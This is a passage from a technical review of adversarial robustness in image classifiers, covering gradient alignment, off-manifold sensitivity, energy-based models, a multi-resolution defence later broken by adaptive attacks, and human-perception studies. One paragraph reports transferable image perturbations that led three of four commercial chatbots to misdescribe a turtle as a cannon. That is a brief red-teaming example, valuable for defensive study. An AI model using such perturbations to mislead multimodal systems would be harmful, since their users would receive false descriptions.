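The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack.

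| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 budget 0.5 | ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Aligned, one photograph | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Aligned, class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Aligned, nearest photograph | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Aligned, diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

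Alignment gave substantial robustness, though adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget gave higher clean accuracy and ℓ2 robustness. But at an ℓ2 budget of 1, twice the one used in adversarial training, the network aligned with the diffusion model kept 30.4% accuracy, against 18.8% for the ℓ2-trained network.

Diffusion alignment did best where adversarial training struggled. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, reached 61.0% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 after diffusion alignment and 43.0% after adversarial training. On STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training images, a ResNet-18 reached 66.0% with diffusion alignment and 46.0% with adversarial training. Raising λ made the gradients more aligned and the networks more robust. Adding the alignment term to an existing form of adversarial training also raised its ℓ∞ robust accuracy from 43.5% to 45.8%.

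This is good evidence that shaping the gradient can make a network robust, but not that resemblance to a class is what makes the difference. Suppose the gradient of each logit were exactly rₜ − x. The logit would then be

Z(x)ₜ = −½‖x − rₜ‖₂² + a constant

and, with equal constants, the network would choose the class with the nearest representative. The gradient of one class's lead over another would be the same everywhere. Such a classifier is smooth and fairly robust, even though it knows nothing about cats beyond one picture. Real networks only partly follow this pattern because they also have to fit the labels, but it could explain why a single arbitrary photograph per class works almost as well as the class average.

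*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* supports this caution. It finds that training a model to concentrate its gradients on image edges, with no other penalty, makes the model significantly more robust. Such gradients look like the image, but they don't need to point toward any particular class. Attacks on at least one published defence also looked meaningful even though the defence was not robust, so alignment does not guarantee robustness.

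### Sensitivity off the data manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain alignment through the data manifold, the small part of pixel space that natural images occupy. From any photograph, some directions lead to other natural images, such as the same dog with its head slightly turned. These directions make up the tangent space. Nearly all other directions lead off the manifold, to pictures that no camera would produce.

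Let f be the network's output for one class, and split its gradient into a part in the tangent space and a part at right angles to it. For small random noise u, the change in f is about ∇f · u, and its mean square is σ²‖∇f‖². If only the off-manifold part of the noise counts, the mean square is σ² times the squared length of the off-manifold gradient. The share of the network's sensitivity that is off the manifold is therefore

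ρ = ‖off-manifold part of ∇f‖² / ‖∇f‖²

Srinivas and colleagues prove that, as noise shrinks to zero, a network is relatively robust off the manifold exactly when its gradient lies mostly along the manifold.

A low ρ requires a very selective gradient. If CIFAR-10 photographs have about 24 dimensions, as the nearest-neighbour estimate suggested, a gradient spread evenly over all 3,072 directions would have a ρ of 0.99.

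Their argument for why robust training lowers ρ starts from the gradient penalty. Because the two parts are at right angles, their squared lengths simply add:

L + λ‖on-manifold part‖² + λ‖off-manifold part‖²

The network needs some on-manifold sensitivity to tell dogs from cats. Training can remove off-manifold sensitivity without raising the loss, because all the training images lie on the manifold. In a linear classifier, for example, the weight on a pixel that is black in every training image gets no training signal. Ordinary gradient descent leaves that weight at its random starting value, which an attacker can exploit, while any penalty on the weights shrinks it to zero.

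This still leaves parts of a natural image that are irrelevant to its class, such as the background. Srinivas and colleagues call the informative part the signal and the rest the distractor. They prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier involves only the signal, and propose that people find a gradient meaningful when it, too, involves only the signal. The background belongs to the signal whenever it helps predict the class, so this account fits the robust network that associated horses with blue sky.

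#### How they measured alignment

Most earlier work had judged gradients by eye. Srinivas and colleagues instead compared each gradient with the score, ∇ log p(x|y), which is the direction that makes an image more typical of its class. They took the score from a diffusion model. If D(x, σ) is the model's denoised version of an image with noise level σ, then the score is

(D(x, σ) − x)/σ²

The researchers measured the resemblance with LPIPS, which compares two images by their activations in AlexNet and agrees fairly well with human judgements of similarity. It is a substitute for the ideal test, which would compare the gradient with that of the best possible classifier, because nobody has such a classifier. The LPIPS score can reflect details that make an image more natural without distinguishing its class. LPIPS was also designed for photographs, not pictures of gradients.

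#### Three regimes of robustness

To estimate the tangent space, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and then reconstructs them. They then measured how much the outputs of CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s changed under on-manifold and off-manifold noise of the same size. They made the networks robust with gradient penalties, randomized smoothing or ℓ2 adversarial training, and repeated each setting with ten random seeds. As they increased the strength of the training, all the methods passed through the same three regimes:

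- **Weak robustness.** The network is accurate but more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise, and its gradients look noisy.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness.** Off-manifold sensitivity has fallen below on-manifold sensitivity, which has barely changed. The network is still accurate, and its gradients most resemble the score.
- **Excessive robustness.** On-manifold sensitivity falls too. Accuracy drops steeply and the gradients become less aligned.

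Alignment also rose and then fell on ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The peak is evidence against a simple link between robustness and alignment, because under such a link alignment would keep rising as robustness increased.

In a separate test, they added the letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distractor. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training widened the difference considerably.

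Zaher and colleagues rely on this account to justify using a robust network to measure distances between images. Srinivas and colleagues are more cautious, acknowledging that the argument above and the measurements do not rigorously explain why robust training suppresses off-manifold sensitivity in deep networks.

### Ignoring what people ignore

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation based on human perception. A person still classifies an image the same way when every pixel changes slightly. Training a network to ignore the same changes rules out features that people cannot use, which pushes the network toward features that people can use.

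They tested this with the same method that Ilyas and colleagues used to rebuild training images. They started from one photograph, x₁, and changed it until the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, R(x), matched those for an unrelated photograph, x₂.

On a standard ResNet-50, the altered image still looked like x₁, although the network's summary of it was nearly the same as its summary of x₂. On a robust ResNet-50, the altered image looked like x₂. With a limit on the size of the change, the standard network's summary could still come close to the target, but the robust network's summary could do so only when the limit was much larger than the one used in training.

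The method could also use the robust network's summaries to recover recognisable versions of images unlike any in the training set, including objects from classes the network had never seen and structured random patterns. Increasing a single entry of R(x) made the same recognisable feature appear whatever the starting image was. For a standard network, the result usually resembled the starting image or showed patterns that were hard to make out.

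These results show that training with a small budget changes the network's behavior far outside that budget, which the first-order approximation cannot explain. The argument from human vision doesn't fully explain it either. People ignore shadows, changes of viewpoint and many other changes too large for an ℓ2 budget of this size, so small-norm training covers only a small part of what people ignore.

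### Robustness does not determine the gradient

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that the gradients of a classifier's logits can be almost anything without affecting its predictions. Adding the same function h(x) to every logit changes each logit's gradient by ∇h(x), which can have any pattern. The probabilities, the loss and the gradient of the loss stay the same because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

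A tiny change in the loss can also change its gradient greatly. Adding a ripple of height 0.001 to the loss can change each gradient entry by 10 if the ripple oscillates quickly enough. Nearly every prediction would stay the same, with or without an attack, so a network could be robust and still have a gradient that looks like noise. This would be a form of gradient masking, because the noisy gradient would make PGD less effective. Robustness alone therefore doesn't guarantee aligned gradients, which must depend on how training shapes the network.

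### Reading a classifier as an energy function

The freedom to add h(x) also suggests what logit gradients might represent. We can give the overall level of the logits a meaning by defining a joint probability for images and labels:

p(x, y) = exp(Z(x)ᵧ) / C

where C is a constant that makes the total 1. Dividing by the sum over labels gives back the softmax formula for p(y|x), so the classifier's answers are unchanged. The same network now also assigns a probability to the image itself:

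p(x) = Σᵧ exp(Z(x)ᵧ) / C

Physicists call the negative logarithm of such an unnormalised probability an energy. Here the energies are E(x, y) = −Z(x)ᵧ and E(x) = −log Σᵧ exp(Z(x)ᵧ), and likely images have low energy. The cross-entropy loss is the difference between them:

L(x, y) = E(x, y) − E(x)

With logits of 4 for dog, 2 for cat and 0 for truck, E(x) is −4.14 and E(x, dog) is −4, which gives the loss of 0.14 from before. Adding 10 to every logit lowers both energies by 10 but doesn't change the loss. Ordinary training therefore does nothing to ensure that real images have lower energy than static.

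If all classes are equally common, p(x|y) is proportional to exp(Z(x)ᵧ), so

∇ log p(x|y) = ∇ₓZ(x)ᵧ

Raising the "cat" logit moves the image toward a typical cat under the network's implicit probabilities. If those probabilities are close to the real ones, the result should look like a cat. This fits Kaur and colleagues' finding that raising the target's logit gave better pictures than lowering the cross-entropy loss, which only requires the picture to look more like a cat than like anything else.

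#### Improving the implicit probabilities

Srinivas and Fleuret tested this reading by training networks to model images better or worse. They used score matching, which brings the gradient of the model's log probability closer to that of the data. Up to a constant, its objective is the average over real images of

trace(∇² log p(x)) + ½‖∇ log p(x)‖²

The second term is a gradient penalty, so part of what makes a network robust is also part of learning to model images.

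One experiment compared CIFAR-100 ResNet-18s trained in four ways, generating images from each by raising the intended class's logit. A separately trained network classified 59.5% of the images from the ordinary network as the intended class. Score matching raised this to 72.8%, and training against the score-matching objective lowered it to 16.4%. The networks with better implicit probabilities also had clearer gradients.

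The direction of these changes supports the energy account, but a plain gradient penalty scored 80.1%, higher than score matching. The measure is also imperfect. The ordinary network's images scored 59.5% even though they looked like noise, probably because adversarial patterns transfer to the second network. None of the four networks produced realistic images.

#### Energy under attack

In *Your Classifier Can Do More*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attack changes the energy of CIFAR-10 images. They included two joint energy-based models (JEMs), which are trained both to classify images and to assign them realistic probabilities. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images.

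| Model | Average energy difference | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.18 | 0.1% |
| JEM | 5.93 | 7.3% |
| SADAJEM, a later JEM | 2.66 | 43.6% |
| PGD adversarial training | 1.46 | 55.1% |
| TRADES | 1.01 | 56.1% |

The more robust models have smaller energy differences, but this is partly a result of how energy is defined. The plotted energy, E(x, y), is the negative of the true class's logit, and an untargeted attack works largely by lowering that logit. A model that resists the attack will therefore usually have a small difference, whether or not it has learned what images look like.

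### Joining adversarial training with generation

A JEM learns by lowering the energy of real images and raising the energy of images it generates. It usually generates them by Langevin dynamics, which combines gradient steps with random noise. Adversarial training is similar, but its comparison images are photographs changed slightly to increase the loss. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* builds on this similarity and proposes attacking the energy instead of the loss during training. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability* (2022) extends the energy-based explanation to training without labels.

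Jiang and colleagues combine the two methods. Their attack searches for nearby images with much higher energy than the original, and training then reduces the energy difference. The network also learns to classify the attacked images and to model real ones. A WideResNet-28-10 trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached 90.4% clean accuracy, 66.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and an FID of 27.4, without additional training images.

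That robust accuracy is surprisingly high. The best of the adversarial training methods they compared reached 55.5% with the same architecture and no generated data. They used AutoAttack without adapting it to their defence, and attacks tailored to specific defences have lowered several such records. Their introduction gives 68.76% as an AutoAttack result, but in their tables that figure is the accuracy under 20-step PGD.

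With only the classification loss on attacked images, the method had an FID of 173.5. Adding the term that reduces the energy difference lowered the FID to 42.6, and adding the term for modelling real images lowered it slightly further, to 39.7. Robust accuracy was 63.0%, 64.7% and 64.6% for the three versions, respectively. Controlling the energy around real images therefore seems to matter much more for generating images than for resisting attacks. But training collapsed partway through in the first version, which may explain some of its poor FID.

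Other work has used adversarial training to build generators. Yin, Li and Rohde, in *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training*, showed that a two-class version learns an energy function for the region where real images occur. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, designed their combined classifier and generator to avoid the instability and poor images that Langevin dynamics causes. They report that their model, when used only as a generator, matches VAR-d16, a leading autoregressive image generator, and beats the diffusion models ADM-G and LDM-4-G. An adversarially trained energy function can therefore produce far better images than the early robust classifiers did.

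### Where the explanations disagree

All these accounts are compatible with aligned gradients in networks trained with noise or gradient penalties. They differ more on what should happen when training is too strong. The first-order argument implies that the gradient keeps shrinking, but gives no reason for it to look worse. In the off-manifold account, alignment should decline once training starts to suppress the differences between real classes, as Srinivas and colleagues found. The account based on human vision also suggests a decline, because a large enough budget includes changes that people do not ignore.

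The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the off-manifold account. If attacks on a standard network only exploited directions in which real images never vary, a new network trained on the attacked images could learn nothing about real photographs. But the new network reached 43.7% accuracy on real photographs, so at least some of the static must lie in directions where photographs of different classes differ, if only slightly.

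The two findings are compatible if the manifold has some thickness. Photographs would then vary a lot in a few directions and very little in many others, and even the small variations could carry information about the class. A robust network must ignore differences that are small compared with the perturbations it is trained to resist, and rely on the large ones. In the linear example, it kept a number only if its class averages differed by more than 2ε. People are also most likely to see the large differences between classes, which may be the simplest reason why robust gradients resemble the target class. Nobody has tested this directly by varying the size of class differences in photographs while keeping their visibility fixed.

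The energy account applies better to images far from any photograph, because it assigns a probability to every point in pixel space, whereas the off-manifold theorem covers only vanishingly small noise. But modeling images well is not enough to make a classifier robust. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, the original JEM had an FID of 38.4 and kept only 4.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. Another model, trained adversarially with an energy-based method, kept 49.0%, and its FID was either 30.7 or 177.9 depending on how the researchers chose the starting images. A poor generated picture may therefore reflect a poor starting point as much as a poor gradient.

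## A defence whose attacks looked meaningful but which was not robust

Ganz and colleagues' networks became fairly robust when trained to have aligned gradients, but a defence is not necessarily robust just because attacks on it produce meaningful-looking images. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposes the "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis", which holds that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically make changes that people can interpret. The paper's classifier seemed to confirm this without any adversarial training, but an attack designed for it later removed most of its measured robustness.

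### How the defence works

The network receives each picture at several resolutions at once. For CIFAR images, these are the original 32 × 32 picture and three copies shrunk to 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4, then enlarged back to full size. The program adds random noise to all four versions, shifts them by up to three pixels and slightly changes their contrast and colour. Stacking the versions gives the network 12 numbers per pixel instead of three. The idea comes from the human eye, whose constant small movements keep changing the image on the retina.

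Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, replaced its first and last layers, and trained it further on ordinary CIFAR images. The learning rate had to be small, because higher rates could give good clean accuracy but not robustness.

They also attached a simple linear classifier to each intermediate layer. In a ResNet-152 without the defence, an attack of 8/255 on the final output left most of these intermediate classifiers nearly as accurate as before, and the target class's probability rose only in the last few layers. Attacks on an early or middle layer likewise affected mainly the layers near it. An attacker would therefore have to fool many layers at once. The test doesn't show how hard that would be, because each attack aimed at a single layer.

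A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions. An ordinary average lets an attacker win by pushing one predictor's logit very high, and CrossMax is meant to prevent this:

1. From each predictor's logits, subtract that predictor's largest logit.
2. From each class's values, subtract the largest value that any predictor gives for that class.
3. For each class, take the median over the predictors. For intermediate layers, which differ in quality, take the k-th highest value instead, such as the third.

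In this example, an attack has fooled one predictor out of three.

| | Dog | Cat | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Predictor 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Predictor 3, fooled | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 2.7 | 8 | 0 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The average gives "cat", while CrossMax still gives "dog".

### The claimed accuracies

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence with the version of AutoAttack for randomised classifiers, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. At the time, the best models on RobustBench had robust accuracies of 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100.

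| Classifier | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions only | 89.2% | 41.4% | 65.7% | 25.0% |
| With intermediate layers | 87.1% | 53.1% | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Three such classifiers combined | 90.2% | 71.9% | 67.7% | 48.2% |
| The same, with light adversarial training | 87.0% | 78.1% | 61.2% | 51.3% |

These would have been remarkable results for so little training. The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 test images, which gives a standard error of about four percentage points. Accuracies recorded after each separate attack in the same tests are also lower. For the three combined classifiers without adversarial training, the lowest is 68.8% on CIFAR-10 and 37.3% on CIFAR-100. The headline figures apparently come from passing the finished adversarial images through the classifier again, with fresh noise that undoes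 some of the attack's successes.

The attack images seemed to support the numbers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran 400 plain gradient steps toward a chosen class on CIFAR-100 pictures, allowing changes of up to 128 brightness levels. The attack turned a pear into two apples by adding an edge down the middle. It turned a cloud into a mountain, with the white of the cloud as snow, and an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and spiky. The same search also produced recognisable pictures of many classes from a plain grey image. Fort and Lakshminarayanan printed four for each of the 100 classes to show that they had not picked favourable ones.

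### The re-evaluation

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) found in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the defence's randomness and its way of combining predictions both cause severe gradient masking.

The arithmetic of CrossMax suggests how. Sort the values that the predictors give one class after step 1, from a₁, the highest, downward. Steps 2 and 3 then give that class a score of

aₖ − a₁

so the gradient of the score passes through only two predictors, the one in k-th place and the one at the top. It carries no information about how to fool the others. As the attack changes the image, other predictors move into those two places and the gradient can change abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan wanted the attacker to face a moving target like this, but it can hide adversarial images from a gradient search without removing them. The random noise and shifts add to the problem, because every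 evaluation of the same image gives a different gradient.

The paper that proposed the defence included a check for gradient masking. In one CIFAR-100 classifier, replacing the k-th highest value with an average lowered robust accuracy from 57.8% to 39.1%. The paper argued that accidental masking would have caused a larger fall. But the version with the average still used the random noise and both subtractions, so its gradients could have been misleading too.

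Zhang and colleagues adapted PGD to the defence with standard techniques, like those Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had used against masked gradients. Their attack ran in up to 20 rounds, each improving on the result of the last. They initially reported robust accuracies near zero.

Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that this result was partly a mistake. PGD has to measure the budget from the original image, but Zhang and colleagues' program started each new round from the already altered image and measured the budget from there. The total change was therefore about 16 brightness steps after two rounds and 24 after three, and it could reach 160 after 20. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error and corrected their paper.

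With the budget enforced, the defence kept about 11% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. A classifier that gives every image the same label would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, so the defence had almost no resistance on CIFAR-10 but some on CIFAR-100.

Fort objects that Zhang and colleagues attacked a simple demonstration version. Fort's own adapted attack on a stronger version, which used all 54 layers that had classifiers attached, left a preliminary robust accuracy of just over 20% on CIFAR-100. The two CIFAR-100 figures don't conflict, because they come from different models and both are upper bounds on robust accuracy. Both are well below the 46.3% first claimed for a single classifier with intermediate layers and the 42.67% of the best adversarially trained model.

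Fort also argues that some of the successful attacks should not count as failures. At a lecture, Fort showed the audience two attacked pictures and a short list of possible classes. Most people chose the same classes as the model, labelling a house as a road and a sea as a mountain. But the pictures were selected, small and blurry, and Fort gives no vote counts. They show that a change of 8/255 can sometimes alter what people report, but not how many of the defence's errors are of this kind.

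### Recognisable pictures from standard models

The same multi-resolution idea can also produce recognisable pictures from models with no defence at all. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, do this with CLIP. They write the image as a sum of components Pᵣ, one for each resolution from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224:

x = ½ + ½ tanh( Σᵣ Rᵣ Pᵣ )

where Rᵣ enlarges an r × r picture to full size and tanh keeps the pixels valid, as in Carlini and Wagner's attack. They then change all the components together to raise CLIP's score for a description such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". Each of the 100 steps averages the gradient over 32 copies of the image, with random noise and random shifts of up to 56 pixels. The search takes seconds and involves no training.

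The main runs used three CLIP models together, though one is enough. Some CLIP models gave much worse pictures for no obvious reason. The search also tends to produce pictures that contain the description as text, so Fort and Whitaker subtract a small part of the score for the phrase "Optical Character Recognition".

#### Why fine noise grows slowly

Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the sum inside the tanh. An ordinary attack with step size α would change that sum by −αg. Taking the same step on every component changes it by

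−α Σᵣ RᵣRᵣᵀ g

Suppose enlarging a component copies each of its values into a block of pixels. Then RᵣRᵣᵀ replaces the gradient at each pixel with the total over its block. In an 8 × 8 block, a gradient that is the same at all 64 pixels moves the block 64 times as far as an ordinary step would. A checkerboard gradient adds up to zero over the block, so it doesn't move this component.

The search can still use the full-resolution component, so it could in principle produce exactly the same static as an ordinary attack. But broad patterns grow much faster, and the picture reaches a high score before fine patterns become prominent.

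Random shifts and noise also help prevent static. Moving an image a few pixels leaves a house recognisable but disrupts a fine pattern that depends on exact pixel positions. Fort and Lakshminarayanan added noise, shifts and multiple resolutions one at a time while searching for a picture of Cambridge University. Full-resolution changes alone gave static. Adding noise brought out a hint of structure, and adding shifts brought out the shapes of buildings. The picture became fully recognisable when they included all the resolutions.

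Fort and Whitaker acknowledge that they have no complete theory of why the method works so well. They report that the power in their pictures falls with spatial frequency f as 1/f², as it does in natural photographs, and take this as a sign that the search is finding natural solutions. But a rough calculation suggests that the method would produce this pattern even if the gradient were pure static. Detail that repeats f times across the image fits only in components with r above about 2f, and each of those magnifies it by (224/r)². Together they give an amplitude roughly proportional to 1/f, so the power, which is the square of amplitude, falls roughly as 1/f².

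The content of the pictures is better evidence than the spectrum. The search contains no description of a volcano or a Cambridge college, so those shapes must come from CLIP. Standard models evidently respond to large, visible features of a class as well as to static, and an ordinary attack finds the static first. Small targeted changes still fool CLIP easily.

The visible features also carry over to other models. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used multi-resolution changes to push a photograph of a sea turtle toward "a cannon" on open copies of CLIP, then showed the results to four commercial chatbots. At a perturbation size of 20/255, all four still described a turtle. At 30/255, three described a cannon, and the fourth mentioned one at 70/255.

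Searching over many images can have a similar effect to searching over many resolutions. In *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021) looked for a single change that would push many pictures toward one class on standard networks such as VGG-16. Averaging the gradient over the pictures cancels whatever is peculiar to each. They also concentrated the change on regions that strongly activate the network's deeper layers, and recognisable features of the target class appeared. They argue that this weakens the case that standard networks are misaligned with human perception. The result shows that the networks contain such features, but it cannot show how much the networks rely on them, because the method selects for visible patterns.

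### Comparing models by their attack images

How meaningful an attack image looks therefore depends on the search as well as the model. The ensemble defence shows that an image's appearance can still mislead when researchers take the precaution of running the same search on every model, as Tsipras and colleagues did with their standard and robust networks.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran the same plain search, starting from a grey image, on three CIFAR-100 classifiers. An ordinary ResNet-152 produced static, the leading adversarially trained model produced suggestive patterns, and their own multi-resolution network produced the clearest pictures. In their two examples, the other two networks also recognised the object in those pictures, except that one labelled a girl "woman". Yet the multi-resolution network had a robust accuracy of only 25.0%, even before anyone designed an attack for it,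 compared with 42.67% for the adversarially trained model. The 25.0% figure is for the version without its intermediate layers, which is apparently the one they used here.

The search was the same, but this defence blurs the picture, shifts it and adds noise within the classifier. When the program shrinks a picture to 4 × 4, each coarse pixel summarises a block of 64 original pixels, so the gradient passed back through the small version is nearly uniform across each block. The input gradient therefore favours broad shapes, for much the same reason as in Direct Ascent Synthesis, whether or not the network also responds to fine patterns that a better attack could find.

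## Whether people see the class the attack aimed for

Most researchers who ran large-budget attacks on robust models judged the results by eye, knowing which class each attack had aimed for. Knowing the target makes it easier to find a cat in an altered picture of a dog. A fairer test is to show the picture briefly to people who do not know the target and count how often they name it.

### Steering people's answers with a robust model

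Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this on 119 people recruited online. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine labels: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. The researchers made the pictures by altering photographs from those classes with PGD under an ℓ2 budget. Each photograph had one untargeted version and eight targeted ones, one for each wrong class.

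The gradients came from four ResNet-50s: a standard model and three robust models trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The experiment concentrated on attack budgets of up to 30, which at 224 × 224 is a root-mean-square change of about 20 brightness levels. The ℓ2 distance between two ImageNet photographs is typically about 130. Random noise with a norm of 30 raised people's error rate only from 11.6% to 13.4%, according to the supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the conference version of the same work.

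Changes of the same size from the robust model with a training budget of 3 had a far larger effect. After an untargeted attack, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original class. After a targeted attack, people chose the target class about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Targeted changes from the standard model had no effect on which class people chose. Blending in a real photograph of the target class, within the same budget, did not help either. The robust model's gradient must therefore add class features much more efficiently than a faint overlay of a photograph does.

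These percentages include a correction for inattention. If a person answers at random on a share γ of trials, with N labels to choose from, and chooses the target at a measured rate p̂, the corrected rate is

p = (p̂ − γ/N) / (1 − γ)

The average γ was 4.9%, which would turn a measured 60% into about 62.5%, so the correction matters little here.

The effect did not depend on starting from familiar photographs. The table shows how often people chose the target class at a budget of 30.

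| Starting image | Target class chosen |
|---|---|
| Photographs from the same dataset | 60% |
| Photographs of the same classes from elsewhere | 51% |
| Arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media | 55% |
| Random noise | 70% |

The figure for noise is probably high partly because noise contains no competing object, and for some classes the pictures made from noise were unconvincing. Gaziv and colleagues also steered people toward animals outside the nine classes by moving the network's internal features toward the average for 60 photographs of the new animal. Success rates for these animals were lower on average. Aiming at two classes at once often produced a single picture with recognisable features of both.

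The model trained with a budget of 1 was less effective than the one trained with a budget of 3. A budget of 10 worked about as well as 3 for targeted changes but worse for untargeted ones. This resembles the peak Srinivas and colleagues found when they measured how well gradients aligned with the score, although three training budgets are too few to locate a peak.

To compare people with networks fairly, the researchers also showed the altered pictures to a second robust network, trained from different starting weights. People typically needed changes about twice as large as this network did to abandon the original class equally often. This gap is much smaller than the one for changes made using the standard model, which disrupted networks at tiny budgets but hardly affected people.

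Gaziv and colleagues call the nearby pictures "wormholes" between categories and consider them a surprising weakness of human vision. They are surprising only if the ℓ2 norm is a good measure of how much a picture has changed. Tramèr and colleagues' swap of a goldfinch for a pineapple was a smaller change by that measure, and noticing the pineapple is not a weakness. In the supplement's tests at a budget of 20, the disruption was about as large after 800 milliseconds of viewing as after 200. If people still see a cat after a longer look, the altered picture probably does show one. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that robust gradients contain features people use, but weaker evidence that people can be fooled.

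The 60% is an average over all eight targets for each photograph. The remaining 40% may include photographs that are far from some classes, or targets that aren't reached by following this model's gradient. People also don't always see the target class in an image that the model assigns to it.

### Standard models can sway people slightly

The standard model in that experiment was a single network. A change that fools many standard networks at once cannot rely on the peculiarities of any one of them, and such changes do affect people, though much less.

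Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, attacked ten ImageNet networks together. They placed a layer in front of the networks that blurs the outer parts of a picture, as the eye does. The attack could change each color value in a picture by up to 32 levels, which is easy to see but usually leaves the object obvious. Thirty-eight people then saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing random patterns that cut short further processing, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog".

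Noise this strong could lower accuracy just by degrading the picture, so as a control the researchers turned each change upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped change has nearly the same statistics, but it altered the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. Each person was tested on one or more of three groups of pictures: pets, vegetables, and spiders and snakes. Accuracy was lower with the upright change than with the flipped one in 61 of the 91 combinations of person and group.

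A second test left the correct label out of the choices. People might see an aeroplane altered toward "dog", with a slightly larger budget of 40, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups, people chose the targeted label more often than chance. Lower picture quality cannot explain this result, because it would not favour one wrong label over the other.

With unlimited time, people generally saw the original object. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the brain may use feedback connections to resist adversarial changes, since the networks they attacked have none and a brief flash gives feedback little time to work. They did not test this, and the attack may instead exploit only the processing that a first glance shares with a feedforward network.

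*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to report the same brief-viewing experiment, with matching numbers of participants. It reports an increase in errors over the flipped control of 4 to 9 percentage points. Another 50 people, given unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, made errors on 13.5% of the attacked pictures and 8.9% of the controls. The attack may therefore work partly by covering up useful parts of the picture.

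The main experiments used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 brightness levels, and no time limit. In the most informative one, each trial showed two altered copies of the same photograph, such as an omelette. An attack had pushed one copy toward "cat" and the other toward a different class, such as "truck". Some blocks of trials asked which copy looked more like a cat, and others asked which looked more like a truck. A person who preferred the sharper or cleaner copy would pick it for both questions, so that preference would cancel out.

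People chose the predicted copy more often than chance, by about 5 to 7 percentage points on average over the four budgets. At 2 brightness levels, they chose it 52% of the time, while a network that had not been used to make the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people is very small, but it is reliable because 389 of them took part. People made few mistakes when asked to name single pictures, even at 16 levels, so choosing the predicted copy doesn't mean that they saw a cat.

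In a direct comparison, changes made with vision transformers influenced people more than changes made with convolutional networks. The transformers' changes tended to follow the edges of objects, and people's preferences correlated weakly with the strength of those edges. The influence therefore seems to come from faint but real structure in the image. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' account of non-robust features, except that people apparently give such features a little weight instead of none.

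Forced-choice tests need careful controls. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could anticipate the labels machines give to many kinds of adversarial image, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found that this agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. It depended on which images and labels the experimenters chose, and people seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When these factors were controlled, agreement fell almost to chance. This objection applies less to the 60% result from robust models, because the original class was always among the nine labels and people had to pass over it to choose the target.

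### Making two models disagree

An attack on one model finds pictures that the model assigns to the target class, and people can then say whether they see that class too. A harsher test looks for a picture that two models assign to different classes, so people must disagree with at least one of the models' labels.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, introduced this method. For models A and B and classes a and b, they searched for an image x with a high value of

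min( p_A(a|x), p_B(b|x) )

where p_A(a|x) is the probability that model A gives to class a. Their full formula also requires each model to give the other class a low probability, because they allowed a model to detect several classes in one picture. The search starts from noise and follows the gradient of this score. Unlike an ordinary attack, it needs no assumption that the true class has stayed the same. If the models disagree, at least one of them must be wrong.

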